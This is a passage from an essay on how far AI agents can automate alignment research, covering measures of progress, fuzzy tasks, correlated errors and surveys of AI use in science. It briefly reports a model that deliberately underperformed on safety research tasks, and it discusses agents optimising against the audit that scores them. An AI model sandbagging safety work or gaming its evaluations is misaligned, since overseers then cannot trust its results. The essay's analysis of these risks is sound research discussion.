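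In the invented subfield with too few mentors, newcomers completed 24 projects and left 6 of the 30 good problems unclaimed. Suppose agents need no mentor but can work only on problems whose results can be scored reliably. If 6 of the 30 problems qualify, agents can take those while newcomers complete the other 24, and output rises to 30. More agents would then add nothing until someone posed new problems. If just 2 qualify, output rises only to 26.

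Cheap labour can go to waste if it is aimed at a poor measure of progress. If AARs had existed in 2024, a lab could have asked them to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and received hundreds of new architectures within a week, without learning whether lower error helped with anything.

A trial on one of Anthropic's own models raises a similar question. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. The result is impressive, and the April study had no comparable test on a production-quality model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only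 the ten failures. Anthropic's full training presumably had to achieve many things that the audit doesn't measure.

Designing a good measure takes both labour and judgement. For the August study, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that it provoked the intended behaviour rather than confusion. A careful newcomer could do much of this. Deciding which behaviours to group together is harder. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, because a method that fixes one may not fix the other. A newcomer who grouped them together might reject a good method because it failed a test of the mechanism it wasn't meant to fix.

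In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups designing measures with conceptual research, which is hard to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He expects agents to take over running experiments first. Better measures would then become more valuable, since each one would allow a great deal of cheap labour to be used productively. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks on which AI companies would compete. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising. The post also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks, so companies can't assume that agents will always do their best work.

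### Problems without a score

Anthropic's conclusion assumes that somebody can design a good measure if they try hard enough, which may be impossible for some of the most important problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an agent to please human judges on such a task would teach it to make the mistakes the judges overlook.

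Alignment has many of these tasks because nobody can safely measure what matters most. A developer can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. Choosing which research to pursue is another such task, close to what alignment researchers call taste.

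Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But if all three tests depend on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and makes every test fail, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%, or 50 times higher than if they failed independently. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to have more errors in common than human research, because copies of one model share their training. More results could then make people more confident without giving them much more evidence.

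Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before anybody notices.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly because mistakes on those are easier to detect, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Emergent misalignment was such a failure until February 2025. An agent told to raise a fixed score on insecure-code training would have had no reason to ask the model about humans and AIs.

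Some tasks between crisp and fuzzy may still be open to automation. Falck, Sabri and colleagues argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) that discoveries made by optimising benchmarks tend not to generalise, and they used an AI judge with a detailed marking guide instead. They trained a small model to direct a much larger coding agent, and it replicated published results better than the larger agent did alone. However, they checked the judge partly by its agreement with human experts, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks where the experts themselves are wrong.

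The share of alignment work without a score limits how much agents can speed up the whole field. Suppose that 40% of the work has a trustworthy score, and that agents make this part free and instant. If the rest takes as long as before, the field speeds up by at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times.

If agents can do 80% of the work, they can speed up research by at most five times. Nobody has measured the actual share. It should grow as researchers design better measures and as agents learn to help with the remaining work.

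### More ideas than tests

Other sciences already show signs of a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

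The survey relied on scientists' own impressions and recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. A longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily better. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

Unlike biologists, alignment researchers can test most ideas on a computer without waiting for cells to grow. The August agents could test an idea within about an hour, so they had no backlog of untested ideas. Alignment is more likely to have a backlog of results that nobody has interpreted or checked. Agents can do some of the routine checking of papers, but people still have to judge what a result means for the safety of a more capable model.

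About half of the surveyed scientists also said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. This could be a particular problem in alignment, where John Wentworth had already complained that researchers choose tractable problems over important ones. AARs save researchers a lot of time on problems where progress can be scored, but other problems take about as long as before. Researchers could spend the saved time on the harder problems, as Wen and colleagues hope, but employers and conferences may still reward quick results.

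Scientists don't seem to have handed the choice of problem to AI yet. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when exploring a subject, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question and asked ChatGPT to refine or assess it. After about a third of requests, they followed up on the model's work, for example to check or revise it, and they did so more often when the work required more expertise.

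In alignment research, AARs most reduce the cost of running experiments on an agenda that somebody else has set. Most fellowships train newcomers to do this work, and the change fits with hiring managers' expectation that they will need fewer juniors for technical execution. Newcomers have also learned judgement partly by running these experiments, so the field could lose one of the ways it produces mentors. On the other hand, a fellow usually sees the outcome of only one choice of project in a summer. With a team of agents, the same fellow could choose several measures, see how 150 attempts affected each one, and find out within a week which were worth raising.
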